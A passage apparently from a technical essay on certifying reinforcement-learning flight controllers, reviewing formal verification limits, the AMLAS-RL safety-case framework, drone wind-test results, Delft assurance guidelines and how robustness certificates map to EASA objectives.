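Levy and Perl object that formal methods can't handle networks of more than a few thousand neurons and need access to the weights. Both objections are weaker here because the manufacturer has the weights and a pitch controller with a few inputs can be small. The size limit is a much stronger objection for a controller that steers by camera.

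A harder problem is writing the property correctly. Imrie and colleagues turned their vehicle's requirements into formulas for PRISM, a program that checks whether a probabilistic model satisfies a stated property. The paper defines code 2 as a collision and code 3 as reaching the goal, but its printed formulas require code 2 with a probability of at least 60% and code 3 with a probability of at most 10%. A vehicle that satisfied them would crash on most missions. The reported results, 60.4% successes and 5.8% collisions, match the intended meaning, so this is probably a misprint, but a verification tool would not have flagged it.

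That formal check also relied on a simplified model, which reduced the vehicle's state to four quantities. The researchers estimated the model's probabilities from 5,000 simulated trials. The calculation was exact for the model, but sampling error or details the model left out could make the result wrong for the vehicle.

### One item in a safety argument

A final position is that the case for approval should not rest on any single method. Imrie and colleagues adapt AMLAS, a framework for supervised learning, to reinforcement learning and call the new version AMLAS-RL. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety claim, the safety requirements, the data and test plans, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence for a written argument that the component is safe, and if a stage fails, the developers return to an earlier one.

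In this scheme, a separate team writes the verification plan and the developers don't see it. This would matter for robustness certificates, because developers who know the noise level and error size in advance can train a controller to do well at exactly those values. A certificate would be part of the verification stage, alongside tests and hazard analysis.

The hazard analysis of Senczyszyn and colleagues would help engineers decide which errors and safety properties to certify, but their test results are too weak to replace a certificate. With a single tree in its way, their simulated drone succeeded on every flight in still air, on 95% of flights in a wind of 4.5 metres a second, and on 55% at 9 metres a second. With a cluster of three trees, it succeeded on only 90% of flights in still air. The researchers concluded that it was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres a second, provided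 the obstacles didn't vary in size. If the 95% comes from 20 flights, the number whose trajectories they show, one flight failed, and the true failure rate could be as high as 22% with 95% confidence. Even in still air, the drone sometimes came closer to obstacles than the rules allowed. The researchers published results for wind and obstacles, but none for the sensor faults on their list.

The guidelines by Ribeiro and colleagues at Delft University of Technology require more evidence as the consequences of failure and the controller's autonomy increase. No authority has adopted them.

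| Level | Match between training simulator and operation | Robustness evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (minor) | Applicant declares a fair match | Declaration that tests covered a fair number of cases | Declaration that existing functions still work |
| C (major) | Shown to be similar to a good degree | Extensive tests over the expected range | Extensive tests again |
| B (hazardous) | Shown to be similar, with the main uncertainties tested | As for C, plus safeguards against rare events | New approval |
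| A (catastrophic) | High-fidelity simulator or safe real operation, with all ranges of uncertainty tested | Tests of all ranges and worst cases, plus safeguards that predict hazards | New approval |

At levels A and B, Ribeiro and colleagues would also restrict a deep network to combinations of states and commands that engineers have already tested. A controller with continuous readings cannot follow this rule literally, because a reading of 9.0137 degrees may never have occurred in a test. A certificate could make the rule workable. If engineers test the command at 9 degrees and certify a radius of 0.67 degrees, the test also covers every reading from 8.33 to 9.67 degrees.

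The wider argument is the most convincing of these positions, because each method depends on something it can't establish itself. For the pitch controller, a closed-loop proof might cover errors up to 6 degrees, while sensor comparison keeps undetected errors below 1.25 degrees. The safety case would still need flight-test evidence for the aircraft model and a hazard analysis showing that staying below 15 degrees keeps the aircraft safe. A weak step could go unnoticed in a long argument with a lot of paperwork. A numerical certificate helps because an independent engineer can recalculate it and see exactly which errors it leaves out.

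The table matches each type of certificate with the EASA objective it could support. No certificate supports LM-11, which concerns the training process, but any certified radius could serve as one of the metrics the applicant defines under LM-02.

| Certificate | Objective it could support | What is missing when the fault is structured |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing radius for one decision | LM-12, and IMP-09 if it covers the version on the aircraft | Faults larger than the radius, and the effect of each command on later readings |
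| Whole-flight smoothing budget | LM-13, for the simulated conditions | A useful allowance for persistent errors; in the 30-second example, it covers a constant bias of only 0.037° |
| Deterministic bounds on one decision | LM-12 and IMP-09 | Evidence that the permitted commands keep the aircraft safe |
| Closed-loop proof | LM-13, IMP-10 and the safety assessment | A validated flight model, and evidence that the fault stays within the error limit |
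| Certificate for a particular fault | LM-13, for that fault | Unlisted faults, and combinations of faults |
| Statistical estimate from random errors | LM-12, for ordinary sensor noise | Biased, frozen or shared errors that the random sampling never produces |
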